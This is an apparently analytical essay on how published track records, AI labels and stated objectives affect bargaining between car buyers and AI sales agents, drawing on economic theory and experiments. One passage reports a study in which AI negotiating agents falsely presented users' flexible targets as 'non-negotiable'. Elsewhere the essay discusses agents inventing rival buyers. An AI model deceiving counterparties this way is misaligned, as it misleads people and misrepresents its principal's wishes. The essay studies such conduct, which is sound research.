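For some kinds of dishonesty, a dealership can offer a warranty instead of a record. Grossman also considers cases where a seller's claims are too costly to check but buyers can see later if the product fails, as when a car breaks down. In these cases, buyers draw the same conclusion from a missing warranty as from a missing record.

Suppose each dealership promises to refund $2,000 if the car turns out to differ from its agent's description. A buyer will then pay $12,000 to any of the three, because the refund would make up the difference. The refunds cost the honest agent's dealership nothing, the middle one $500 a car on average, and the worst one $1,000. After refunds they keep an average of $12,000, $11,500 and $11,000 a car, the same as they would have earned by publishing reliable records.

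A refund depends on an event that someone can confirm. A mechanic can find signs of an accident, but a buyer misled about a rival would never know to claim a refund. Track records are therefore most valuable for lies that customers never discover.

### A record of stubbornness

A record can also show how rarely an agent backs down. Suppose the agent has described the car correctly, so the car is worth $12,000 to the buyer, and the agent asks for $11,500. With probability *p*, the agent will refuse to go lower. Otherwise, it will drop its price to $10,500 if she holds out. If she holds out and the agent refuses, another customer takes the car.

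Accepting $11,500 gains her $500. Holding out gains her $1,500 if the agent yields and nothing if it refuses, for an average gain of (1 − *p*) × $1,500. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, so she should hold out if *p* is lower and accept if it is higher.

| Situation | What she does | Her average gain | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is 0.8, but she thinks it is low | Holds out | $300 | 20% |
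| *p* is 0.8, and she has read the record | Accepts | $500 | 100% |
| *p* is 0.3 | Holds out | $1,050 | 70% |

If the agent is already stubborn and she wrongly thinks it is flexible, the record is worth $200 to her because it keeps her from losing a car she would gladly have bought for $11,500.

However, the dealership can decide how stubborn its agent is. If the agent's *p* is 0.3, buyers hold out. The dealership's reservation price is $9,000, so it makes $1,500 in the 70 percent of cases where the agent yields, or $1,050 on average. If it secretly raised *p* to 0.8, buyers would still hold out, and its average profit would drop to $300 because it would lose most of its sales. If buyers could see that *p* was 0.8, they would accept $11,500, and the dealership's profit would rise to $2,500.

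A published record makes stubbornness profitable. If publishing records leads dealerships to raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.8, the buyer's average gain falls from $1,050 to $500. More deals go through because nobody holds out anymore, and the total gain to both sides rises from $2,100 to $3,000. A regulator who judged the rule by the number of completed sales would consider it a success, even though the average buyer was $550 worse off.

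Economists call this commitment, which means convincing the other side that one will not move from a position. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, trace the tactic to a 1956 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. A negotiator presents a position as fixed, or as beyond their authority to change, to force the other side to concede. A car salesman does this when he says his manager won't allow another dollar off.

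AI agents already present some of their users' flexible wishes as fixed limits. Pan and colleagues counted how often this happened in 11,200 negotiations between agents, across seven games and eight models. It happened in 2.92 percent of runs when the agent had only written instructions and in 17.35 percent when it could consult a simulated user. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

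The tactic hardly affected what the agents earned (the typical correlation was 0.08), possibly because the other agent had no reason to believe it. A published record showing that the agent had refused to move in 80 percent of earlier bargains would provide one.

### How long each side holds out

A real buyer can often refuse, wait a few days and then accept the original price. Waiting is worse for her than buying right away, but much better than losing the car. The standard theory of this situation comes from Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Levin (2006) explains, in lecture notes with the same title, that in earlier models the outcome depended heavily on who made the offers and how quickly. In Abreu and Gul's model, it depends mainly on a small chance that one side is obstinate.

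Suppose the agent insists on $11,500 and the buyer on $10,500. Each side is either obstinate and will never give in, or flexible and only pretending to be obstinate, in which case it can give in at any moment. The surplus is $3,000, so the agent is demanding five sixths of it and the buyer half.

Suppose the buyer gains $500 if she gives in today and $1,500 if the agent gives in first. Each day of delay costs her 10 percent of the $500, or $50, because she needs a car. Waiting a day therefore risks $50 for a chance at $1,000 more, so she is indifferent between waiting and giving in when the chance that the agent gives in that day is 50/1,000, or 5 percent. She would wait if the chance were higher and give in if it were lower.

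The dealership makes the same calculation. Giving in leaves it with $1,500, and if delay costs it 2 percent a day, waiting a day costs $30. Outlasting the buyer would bring it another $1,000, so it is indifferent between giving in and waiting when her chance of giving in is 3 percent a day.

In general, if side *i* demands a share α*ᵢ* of the surplus and side *j* loses value at rate *rⱼ* by waiting, side *i* must give in at the rate

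λ*ᵢ* = *rⱼ*(1 − α*ᵢ*) / (α*ᵢ* + α*ⱼ* − 1).

The numerator is what side *j* loses by waiting, and the denominator is what side *j* gains if side *i* gives in. With the agent's five sixths, the buyer's half and her 10 percent, the formula gives 5 percent a day, as before.

As the days pass without a concession, each side becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate, because some of those only pretending to be obstinate would have conceded by then. Abreu and Gul prove that both sides must become certain at the same moment. If one side became certain first, a flexible bargainer on that side would give in immediately, so a pretender on the other side would have held out just beforehand to benefit from that concession.

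A side that starts with probability *z* of being obstinate needs ln(1/*z*)/λ days to make the other side certain that it is. If the agent starts at 5 percent and the buyer at 20 percent, the agent needs about 60 days and the buyer about 54. The slower side has to make up the difference by sometimes giving in at the start, so the agent gives in immediately with a probability of 27 percent. If the buyer is only pretending to be obstinate, she can expect to gain $769.

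Suppose the agent's record shows a 30 percent chance that it is obstinate. It needs only 24 days, so she is now the slower side. She has a 59 percent chance of giving in at once, and her expected gain falls to $500, the same as if she had accepted the first price. People don't haggle over a hatchback for two months, and the exact figures depend at least as much on the starting probabilities as on the rates I have assumed. But a record can evidently hurt her even if it shows an agent that refuses much less often than two times in three.

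Impatience matters as much as stubbornness in this theory. A side is stronger if its opponent loses a lot by waiting, which fits the strong effect of patience in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

People behave roughly as Abreu and Gul predict. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation: Experimental Evidence*, put obstinate bargainers into a laboratory version of the game and found that the other players imitated them. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) reports that in the version published in 2015, players also made more aggressive demands and held out longer than the theory predicts.

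A public reputation for toughness can also hurt the negotiator who has it. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player who bargains with two others at once, each of whom sees any concession made to the other. The central player can't concede to one and still seem unyielding to the other, so it never does better than it would in two separate bargains. It does worse if its initial reputation for obstinacy lies between those of its two opponents. If its initial reputation is at least as strong as both of theirs, linking the bargains makes no difference. A dealership probably has a stronger reputation for obstinacy than ordinary car buyers, so its customers can't count on this effect to protect them.

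### Which records to show

The theory supports publishing records of honesty and promise-keeping before records of stubbornness. Buyers get cars that match their descriptions when a dealership improves its honesty record, but they pay more for the same car when it improves its record of stubbornness.

Promises can be grouped with honesty because the buyer wants to be able to believe them. If the agent promises that the dealership won't add $600 in fees at signing and the buyer can't rely on that, she has to offer less to cover the risk. A record of kept promises lets the dealership charge a higher price and leaves her no worse off. But she does better when she has reason to doubt a threat to walk away.

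One objection is that buyers need to know about stubbornness too, since the buyer who held out against a *p* of 0.8 did worse for it. Suppose half of all agents have a *p* of 0.8 and half have a *p* of 0.3. Without records, the buyer faces an average *p* of 0.55, so she holds out against everyone and gains $675 on average. With records, she accepts the stubborn agents' price and holds out against the flexible ones, which raises her average gain to $775. The objection is right that the information is worth something, in this case an average of $100.

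The gain lasts only if most of the flexible agents stay flexible. Each one that hardens to 0.8 costs its buyers $550, and once about 36 percent have hardened, buyers as a group are worse off than they were without records. More than a third probably would harden, since doing so raises a dealership's profit from $1,050 to $2,500 per customer.

Competition could stop them. If the buyer reads the records before she chooses a dealership, she can go straight to a flexible agent and expect $1,050, and the stubborn agent loses a customer. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite a 2002 result by Compte and Jehiel that toughness need not help when bargainers have other options. If another dealership offered her the same hatchback for $11,200, she would gain $800, so she would refuse to pay the first agent $11,500, whatever its record. Disclosing a record of stubbornness therefore helps the buyer most on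 a comparison site and hurts her most in the middle of a negotiation, when she has already settled on one car.

Publishing a market-wide average would give buyers much of the benefit of individual records with less risk. Suppose every agent has a *p* of 0.8 and a consumer group publishes that average. The buyer who thought agents were flexible learns to accept, and gains the same $200 as she would from an individual record. But no dealership can make its own threats more believable by hardening its agent, because one agent barely moves the average. Akerlof saw it as a problem that averages leave a seller little reason to become more honest, but here that weak incentive is an advantage because it also leaves dealerships little reason to harden their agents.

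How often an agent has gone below a price it called final is an awkward statistic because it measures both honesty and stubbornness. If the agent bluffs 70 percent of the time, a buyer who believes it accepts $11,500 and misses out on an average of $550, so she would want to see that figure. But once the dealership has to publish it, the easiest way to improve it is to have the agent stop backing down. An agent that never backed down could then call $11,500 final and be believed, and the buyer would again be left with $500.

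For that reason, an individual agent's honesty record should cover what it says about the car, rival buyers and fees, while its claims about final prices should be reported only as part of a market average. Buyers then couldn't tell which agents habitually bluff about final prices, but the average would at least show them that agents often move from a price they have called final. A dealership might still want to show an individual buyer how firm its agent is, perhaps on condition that she reveals something in return. She should ask what the dealership expects to gain by telling her.

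## Learning from auctions and online marketplaces

In theory, sellers who can prove they have been honest get better prices. Researchers could test this unusually cleanly on eBay, because one person could sell there under several names.

### What a good record earns

For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on the site. His score, the number of users who had rated him favorably minus the number who had rated him unfavorably, was above 2,000, and he had a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of old Valentine cards. For each pair, a random draw decided which lot he sold under his own name and which under one of seven new identities with no ratings. He packed and shipped everything with the same care and listed the lots in each pair two weeks apart so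 that bidders would not notice the match.

Swanson sold 63 percent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 percent of those listed under the new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, since the data are consistent with any premium from zero to about 18 percent. Loyal customers may explain part of the premium. Swanson's past customers accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on lots under his established name and 11 percent on the others.

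Buyers paid the new identities less, even though the same man was selling under them. An honest AI agent would probably face a similar discount when a dealership first installs it, and again whenever the dealership changes it so much that its old record no longer applies.

A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints that the goods did not match the description. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs. The sellers with complaints sold 40 percent of their lots and those without sold 46 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. There was also no sign that buyers paid less to the sellers with complaints.

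Those buyers ignored information that helps predict a seller's later ratings. In older eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 good ratings and a clean history later got a neutral or bad rating in 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for similar sellers with one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders never clicked through to the comments and looked only at the overall score on the listing, which hardly differed between the sellers. They support this guess with another study, which found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started showing it beside the score in 2003.

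The experiment supports only part of the theory. Buyers paid more to a seller with a long, good record, but they didn't make the fine distinctions that would reward a dealership for each percentage point it cut from its agent's rate of misdescription. Car buyers have much more at stake than postcard collectors and may read records more carefully. But eBay customers complain about things they can see, such as a torn card, while a car buyer can't see that an agent has invented a rival buyer.

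### Publishing bad news along with good

Auction theory gives sellers a reason to publish unfavorable facts as well as favorable ones. In *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, Milgrom and Weber (1982) proved that if bidders' estimates of an item's value tend to rise and fall together, the seller gets the highest average price by committing in advance to publish everything it knows. Economists call this the linkage principle. Bidders profit from private knowledge, and published facts reduce that advantage.

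Suppose two dealers bid for a used car that is equally likely to be worth $8,000 or $12,000 to both of them. Each takes a quick look and guesses its value. Each guess is right three times out of four. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In equilibrium, a dealer who guesses $8,000 bids $8,400, and one who guesses $12,000 bids $11,600.

| The dealers' hunches | Chance | Average worth of the car | Price |
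|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 5/16 | $11,600 | $11,600 |
| One good, one bad | 6/16 | $10,000 | $8,400 |
| Both bad | 5/16 | $8,400 | $8,400 |

The average price is $9,400, although the car is worth $10,000 on average. The $600 gap comes entirely from the middle row, where the dealer with the good hunch gets the car cheaply because the other dealer is pessimistic. If the seller publishes the car's true condition, both dealers bid exactly what it is worth and the average price rises to $10,000.

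But the seller doesn't gain on every car. Publishing raises the average price of a good car from $10,200 to $12,000 and lowers the average price of a bad one from $8,600 to $8,000. The seller would therefore like to publish only the good reports, and bidders would soon learn to distrust any car without a report. So the principle requires the seller to commit, before anyone knows what the reports contain, to publishing all of them.

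Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015), in *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*, tested disclosure in real wholesale auctions, where car dealers buy their stock. Inspectors had written condition reports on the cars, and which ones bidders could see was random. Across nine of the weekly sales listed in the paper's appendix, 2,528 cars were offered with their reports published and 2,374 with them withheld.

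Publishing the reports raised revenue, as the linkage principle predicts. But *The Effect of Information on Auction Outcomes* (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer, 2010), an earlier version of the study, found the largest gains among the best and worst cars. In the two-dealer example, bad cars sell for less when their condition becomes public, so the linkage principle can't be the main explanation for the gains.

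Tadelis and Zettelmeyer's explanation is that dealers want different kinds of car, and the reports help them find the right ones. Suppose a clean car and a battered car go on sale in neighboring lanes at the same time. Two dealers who sell to wealthy customers would pay up to $12,000 for the clean car and $6,000 for the battered one. Two who sell cheap cars would pay up to $10,000 and $8,000. Without reports, one dealer of each kind may turn up in each lane and judge the car there. The clean car then sells for $10,000 and the battered one for $6,000, because bidding stops when the dealer with the lower limit drops out. With reports, both upmarket dealers go to the clean car and bid it up to $12,000. The other two bid the battered car up to $8,000, so its seller gets $2,000 more even though the report reveals the damage.

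An agent's record could sort customers in the same way. A buyer who hates haggling might choose a dealership whose agent names a fair price and keeps to it, while a patient buyer might prefer an agent that starts high and comes down a long way. Each dealership would then get customers who suit it. But customers would have to see the records before choosing where to shop, just as the dealers saw the reports before choosing a lane.

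The comparison is weak in other ways. The bidders in the experiment were professionals who presumably knew what a condition grade meant, and several of them competed for each car, whereas the hatchback buyer is an amateur who faces the agent alone. A car's condition also stays the same after the inspection, but a dealership can retrain its agent in response to whatever the record measures. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for putting records on a comparison site, but it provides little evidence about showing one to a buyer halfway through a negotiation.

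Even when disclosure raises a seller's revenue, the seller may not want to disclose everything. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions*, Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues found that a seller earns the most by letting bidders with low valuations learn exactly what the item is worth to them, while keeping those with high valuations from learning just how high theirs are. Few others compete at the top, so a bidder who knew that she valued the item far more than anyone else would keep most of the difference. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale would share the seller's interest in higher revenue, and might publish plenty of information while withholding some that buyers could use.

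### Bidders who turned open auctions into threats

Disclosed information can also reach people who use it against the other side of the market. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licenses to use radio frequencies since 1994. Companies bid on many local licenses at once, in rounds, until nobody wants to raise any bid. In the early auctions, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name after each round.

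*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies the auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, both wanted Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. After the two had outbid each other there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the top bid at $287,000. USWest used the last three digits to signal that it was retaliating for McLeod's bids on Rochester. McLeod had to offer $58,000 more than before to take Waterloo back. When McLeod kept bidding for Rochester, USWest bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's Iowa markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

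A computer search of the auction's 23,157 bids, followed by a manual check, found 37 such bouts, some with coded digits and some without. In 19 of them, the company that retaliated won the license it was after within five rounds. Six of the 153 bidders did this regularly, and together they won about 40 percent of the spectrum on sale. On two of the three blocks of frequencies, they paid $2.52 per person in the area covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

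Some of that gap has causes other than the threats. After Cramton and Schwartz adjusted for differences between markets and for Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. On the third block, where competition was stronger, the two groups' raw averages were almost the same. The licenses that bidders won directly through threats sold for only about $12 million to $18 million less than expected, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz think the full loss was larger, because bidders known to be willing to retaliate can keep rivals away without doing so. That is plausible, but their evidence about the bidders' intentions is circumstantial, and the six companies may have paid less for other reasons.

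The FCC first made bidders choose from a menu of fixed increments, which stopped them from signaling through coded digits in their bids, but they could still retaliate without them. For its 2006 auction, the agency announced in the Federal Register (2006) that it would hide bidders' identities unless there was enough competition, meaning that the bidders were together eligible to bid for at least three times the spectrum on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

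*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes how Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. In the next round, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led for 55 rounds and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

The FCC's *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007) required anonymous bidding in the next big sale, in 2008, whatever the level of competition, partly to stop established companies from keeping out new ones. Bidders saw the highest bid on each license after every round, but they learned who had made it only when the auction was over. Bouts of retaliation fell from 38 in the 2006 auction to 17 in 2008 on Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, but only from 317 to 275 on their loosest. The two auctions also sold different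 licenses, so the figures are suggestive at best.

Hiding bidders' names did not stop observers from guessing them, and at least one bidder objected to it. RCR Wireless (2008), a trade publication, noted that commentators were as confident as ever about who was bidding, and that most believed Google had pushed one national package to $4.6 billion before Verizon took over. Bajari and Yeo report that MetroPCS, one of the bidders, objected that small firms need to know who else is bidding because it reassures their lenders.

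In these auctions, the companies that misused the information were the seller's customers, who shared an interest in low prices, but in the car trade the danger would come from rival dealerships, which share an interest in high prices. Suppose a city requires every dealership to publish each deal its agent makes, including the price, as soon as it closes. Reading every published deal would be tedious for a person, but an AI system could do it with almost no effort. If one dealership sold a hatchback for $9,800, a competitor's software could respond within minutes by cutting its own price on the first dealership's best-selling model, then restore the price the next day. After a few such episodes, the first dealership would understand that discounts were unwelcome, and buyers would pay more even though the rule was meant to help them.

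A count of how often each agent invented a rival buyer carries much less of this risk, because it doesn't reveal who cut a price, when, or on which car.

### Ratings that stop distinguishing good sellers from bad

Many marketplaces rely on their customers to create track records. On eBay, buyers and sellers rated each other, and until 2007 each rating appeared as soon as someone submitted it. A seller could therefore wait to see the buyer's rating and give a similar one in return.

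*Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found clear signs that sellers retaliate against negative ratings, using data on about 700,000 sales from seven countries. The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings of a sale, where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement, was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. When both sides left a poor rating, the seller's came second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

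Buyers who expect retaliation have a reason not to report a bad sale. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of eBay sales, while only about 1 percent of the ratings of sellers were negative. Two thirds of the users in one of their samples had a perfect record. But reciprocity also helped get many successful sales onto the record, because sellers would leave a good rating and ask for one in return.

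One remedy is to hide both ratings until each side has submitted one or a deadline passes. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, switched to this system in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, also hid ratings at first, and buyers there left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating in 19 percent of cases, compared with 1.4 percent on eBay in the United States. Brazilian post and payment services may account for some of that difference. eBay instead kept its open ratings and added detailed scores that only buyers could give, and sellers could not see who gave which score.

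*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports an experiment by Airbnb, the home-rental site, that compared reviews shown at once with reviews hidden until both sides had written one. Hiding reviews led users to write more of them, partly because they were curious to see what the other side had written. It also reduced retaliation and lowered ratings, presumably making them more honest. But it did not reduce adverse selection, the process by which bad sellers crowd out good ones, which better ratings are supposed to prevent.

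A second Airbnb experiment was similarly disappointing. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied coupons for guests who reviewed a listing that had no reviews yet. The coupons brought in more reviews, and harsher ones on average, but the listings sold as many nights as before and the quality of stays didn't improve. Together, the two trials suggest that an accurate record may not be enough by itself to improve a market.

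Ratings can lose their value even without retaliation. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) argues that people hesitate to harm the person they are rating, which pushes scores up over time. A four-star rating is neutral when the average seller has 4.0 stars but harms the seller once the average reaches 4.8, so a mildly satisfied customer gives five and raises the average further. Eventually nearly every seller has close to the top score, and ratings no longer help buyers choose.

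It is unclear how far this would apply to AI agents. Customers may feel less guilty about giving two stars to software, unless they think of the salesman whose bonus depends on the rating. Retaliation should matter less to someone who buys a car every four years and has no rating of her own to protect. More seriously, customers can rate only what they notice. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents did not notice that they got worse prices, so hiding their fairness ratings until both sides had submitted them would not have made those ratings more informative.

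### What to show, to whom and when

A dealership agent's track record would be better based on an independent count of the conversations in which it made a false statement than on customers' opinions. The eBay evidence suggests putting that count next to the price on the listing, since buyers may never open a separate page.

An agent's track record has to include the number of conversations it covers. An agent that lies in one conversation out of ten has a 28 percent chance of getting through twelve without a lie, so a clean record of twelve proves little, but it has practically no chance of getting through 400. Showing the number of conversations alongside the record lets buyers treat a new agent as unknown without assuming that it is dishonest, and lets an honest agent eliminate its initial discount by building a longer record.

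Platforms need more detail than buyers do. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat* that platforms use reputation data to help struggling sellers improve and to remove bad ones. A car marketplace that could read the flagged conversations might suspend an agent that kept inventing rival buyers. This would protect customers who never look at a record, and the Airbnb results suggest that relying on customers alone may achieve little. Rival dealerships should not see individual deals in real time. If researchers or regulators need prices, they can get them in confidence, and the public can see averages some months later.

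A buyer should see the track record of a dealership's agent before she picks a dealership, and the decision to publish that record should be made before the agent's first conversation. A marketplace could require each dealership to agree by then that its results will be published every quarter, whatever they are. Otherwise dealerships with bad results will find reasons to opt out.

None of these studies tested a record of how honestly a seller bargained, so a marketplace that wants to introduce one should begin with an experiment, as the car auctions did. It could show the records to a random half of its visitors and compare where the two groups shop, what they pay and how often they buy. This would measure how buyers respond but not how dealerships do, because dealerships would set up their agents the same way for both groups. To see whether agents become more honest or merely more stubborn,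 the marketplace would have to publish the records in some cities and withhold them in others.

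## Choosing between an AI label, a stated objective and a record

Before the hatchback buyer types anything in the dealership's chat window, the dealership could tell her only that she is writing to an AI. It could also tell her that it instructed the agent to get the highest price it could, or that the agent made false statements in 6 of its last 400 conversations. Laws may require the AI label anyway, so the practical choice is often what to add to it. Experimenters have tested labels many times and stated objectives a few times. In most of these experiments, people who saw only the label treated the machine worse than they would have treated a person.

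### What the label does by itself

*Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players decide separately whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn more in any one round by defecting. Half the participants played another person, and half played a bot that ran a learning algorithm. Within each half, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot and told the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the bot's conduct from that of its label.

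People cooperated 46 percent of the time with bots and 41 percent with humans. But those who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The gap was not significant in the first round. It appeared in the second, even when the partner had just cooperated, and lasted through all 50 rounds. The label may also have made the bots worse partners, because the algorithm lowers its expectations when a partner keeps defecting and pursues mutual cooperation less as those expectations fall.

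As a simple remedy, the researchers then told another 190 people, all playing a bot, that the data suggested people are better off treating the bot as if it were human. These people behaved much like those who had seen only the label. A dealership that writes "our agent is fair" beside its AI label is giving the same kind of bare assurance and probably won't get better results.

The label did far more damage in a field experiment on sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. These customers were curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

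The drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before, so it would probably be smaller today. Late disclosure also reduced the drop. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019) reports that some customers learned about the bot only after the conversation or after they had bought something. Late disclosure protects the seller's revenue, but a car buyer who finds out after signing can no longer use the information.

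In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three people divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value with every second of delay. Like the other experiment, this one involved no haggling. The screen marked each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all 2,234 players were people, and none knew their own label.

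In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled human. If the dealership lost the same percentage of its half of the hatchback's surplus, it would lose about $270. When players labeled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave 3.3 points to the opponent labeled human and 2.4 to the one labeled AI.

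Exclusion from deals explains only part of the gap. Players labeled as AI were in the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the others. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the gap to worse terms in the deals that AI-labeled players joined. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds, although the three players could watch one another throughout.

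There is little evidence that buyers would be kinder to a dealership's agent if they were reminded that it works for somebody. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were independent agents and others that people had delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 a round when the AI was described as independent and £0.148 when it was described as acting for a person. The data can't quite rule out a modest benefit from mentioning the human.

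In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in an Osaka laboratory bargain over 100 points, some with one another and some with a real AI, GPT-5.4. One side made an offer, the other could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first side could then make a final offer. If they agreed on the second offer instead of the first, both lost points to the delay. The opening player kept only 60 percent of their agreed share, and the other player only 40 percent of theirs.

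People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to the AI, a difference equivalent to $105 on a $3,000 surplus. But they accepted opening offers below 50 points about as often from the AI (86.0 percent) as from humans (85.3 percent).

For a third group, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. Opening offers to the AI stayed at 38.3 points, but people now accepted 97.6 percent of its lopsided offers. Fu and colleagues interpret this as concern for the person who would lose money if the bargain failed. That may be right, but they had not told participants directly that someone else could receive the AI's points, only that a participant's own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Some people may therefore have been thinking of themselves. Each group had only 26 members, who each answered several offers, so a few people could have shifted the percentages substantially.

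The penalty isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. In Jahan and Mell's *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (2025), 82 Americans negotiated over antiques and other goods with the same scripted opponent, described as either a human or an AI. The description had no significant effect on how often they lied or how well they did, though a study of that size could miss a moderate effect. They felt less engaged when they thought the opponent was an AI.

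People may also ignore an AI label when they can't connect it to anyone's behavior. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), players saw only their group's total contributions, and labeling one member as AI changed what people gave by less than 5 percent of their endowment.

In Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues' *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people who knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested. People who were unsure whether an AI was deciding behaved normally, according to Petrova's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). A dealership would therefore prefer to leave the label off, whether its agent is honest or not.

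### When experience gives the label a meaning

People can learn to prefer a partner labeled as AI if they see enough of what it does. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) showed this in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points. The selector could ask two candidates one question and read their answers, then either keep the points or give them to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30. The chosen candidate returned as many as it liked.

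Selectors played with groups of five human candidates and five GPT-4o bots, with a new pairing each round. The bots had the rules of the game and a made-up personality, but no instructions about strategy. They were generous, returning 19.1 points on average in the first experiment, compared with 11.4 for the humans. Their returns also varied less, and they kept more closely to their promises.

When nothing on the screen identified the bots, selectors did not prefer them. They chose a human in 45 percent of rounds, chose a bot in 41 percent, and kept their points in the rest. They could have told the two apart by length, because the bots' answers averaged 120 characters and the humans' averaged 48. Someone who always picked the longer answer would have chosen the best-paying candidate in 76 percent of rounds. In the second half of the game, selectors chose that candidate in 63 percent of rounds.

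The selectors failed because they attributed payments to the wrong type of candidate. After a bot paid well, they expected more from humans, and after a human paid badly, they expected less from bots. They ended up expecting 12.8 points from humans and 13.7 from bots, which was too high for the humans and far too low for the bots.

In the second experiment, some groups saw an icon that marked each candidate as human or bot. In the first two rounds, selectors favored humans, choosing them 53 percent of the time and bots 36 percent. They did not expect the bots to pay less, so they seem simply to have preferred dealing with people. By the second half, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent. The icon let them form separate impressions of humans and bots, and their impression of the bots was better.

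A third experiment extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. As before, selectors who saw the icons shifted from choosing humans to choosing bots. Selectors who didn't see the icons also eventually chose bots more often than humans, but many of them stopped investing and kept their points. Those with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to stop, so hiding the bots' identity led some people to miss profitable deals.

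This is the best evidence for labels, but a car buyer could not count on the same benefit. The selectors saw what both candidates would have paid after every round, whereas she may never learn whether the rival buyer existed. The label was also unusually informative, because the five bots in each group ran on the same model and behaved alike. Dealerships' agents differ in their models, instructions and training. If one cheats her, she might conclude that AI agents cheat and avoid an honest one next time.

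Experience did not always help the labeled partner, and it made little difference in 50 rounds with Ishowo-Oloko's bots or in ten rounds of Godazgar's game. Jiang's bots paid much better than the humans beside them, while Godazgar's "AI" players were people and presumably behaved like everyone else. Perhaps people drop their preference for humans when the machine is visibly better but keep it when the machine is only as good. If so, an honest agent's record would help it most when buyers can compare it with other sellers' records, including those of humans.

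The kind of good conduct an agent shows also affects how people treat it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played the prisoner's dilemma after exchanging messages with their partners. Some partners were openly labeled AI agents with one of three personalities. Selfish agents mostly defected, and people cooperated with them least. "Cooperative" agents always cooperated and kept every promise, yet people cooperated with them less than with humans. Only "fair" agents, which balanced their own interest against the common one and occasionally broke a promise, received as much cooperation as humans did.

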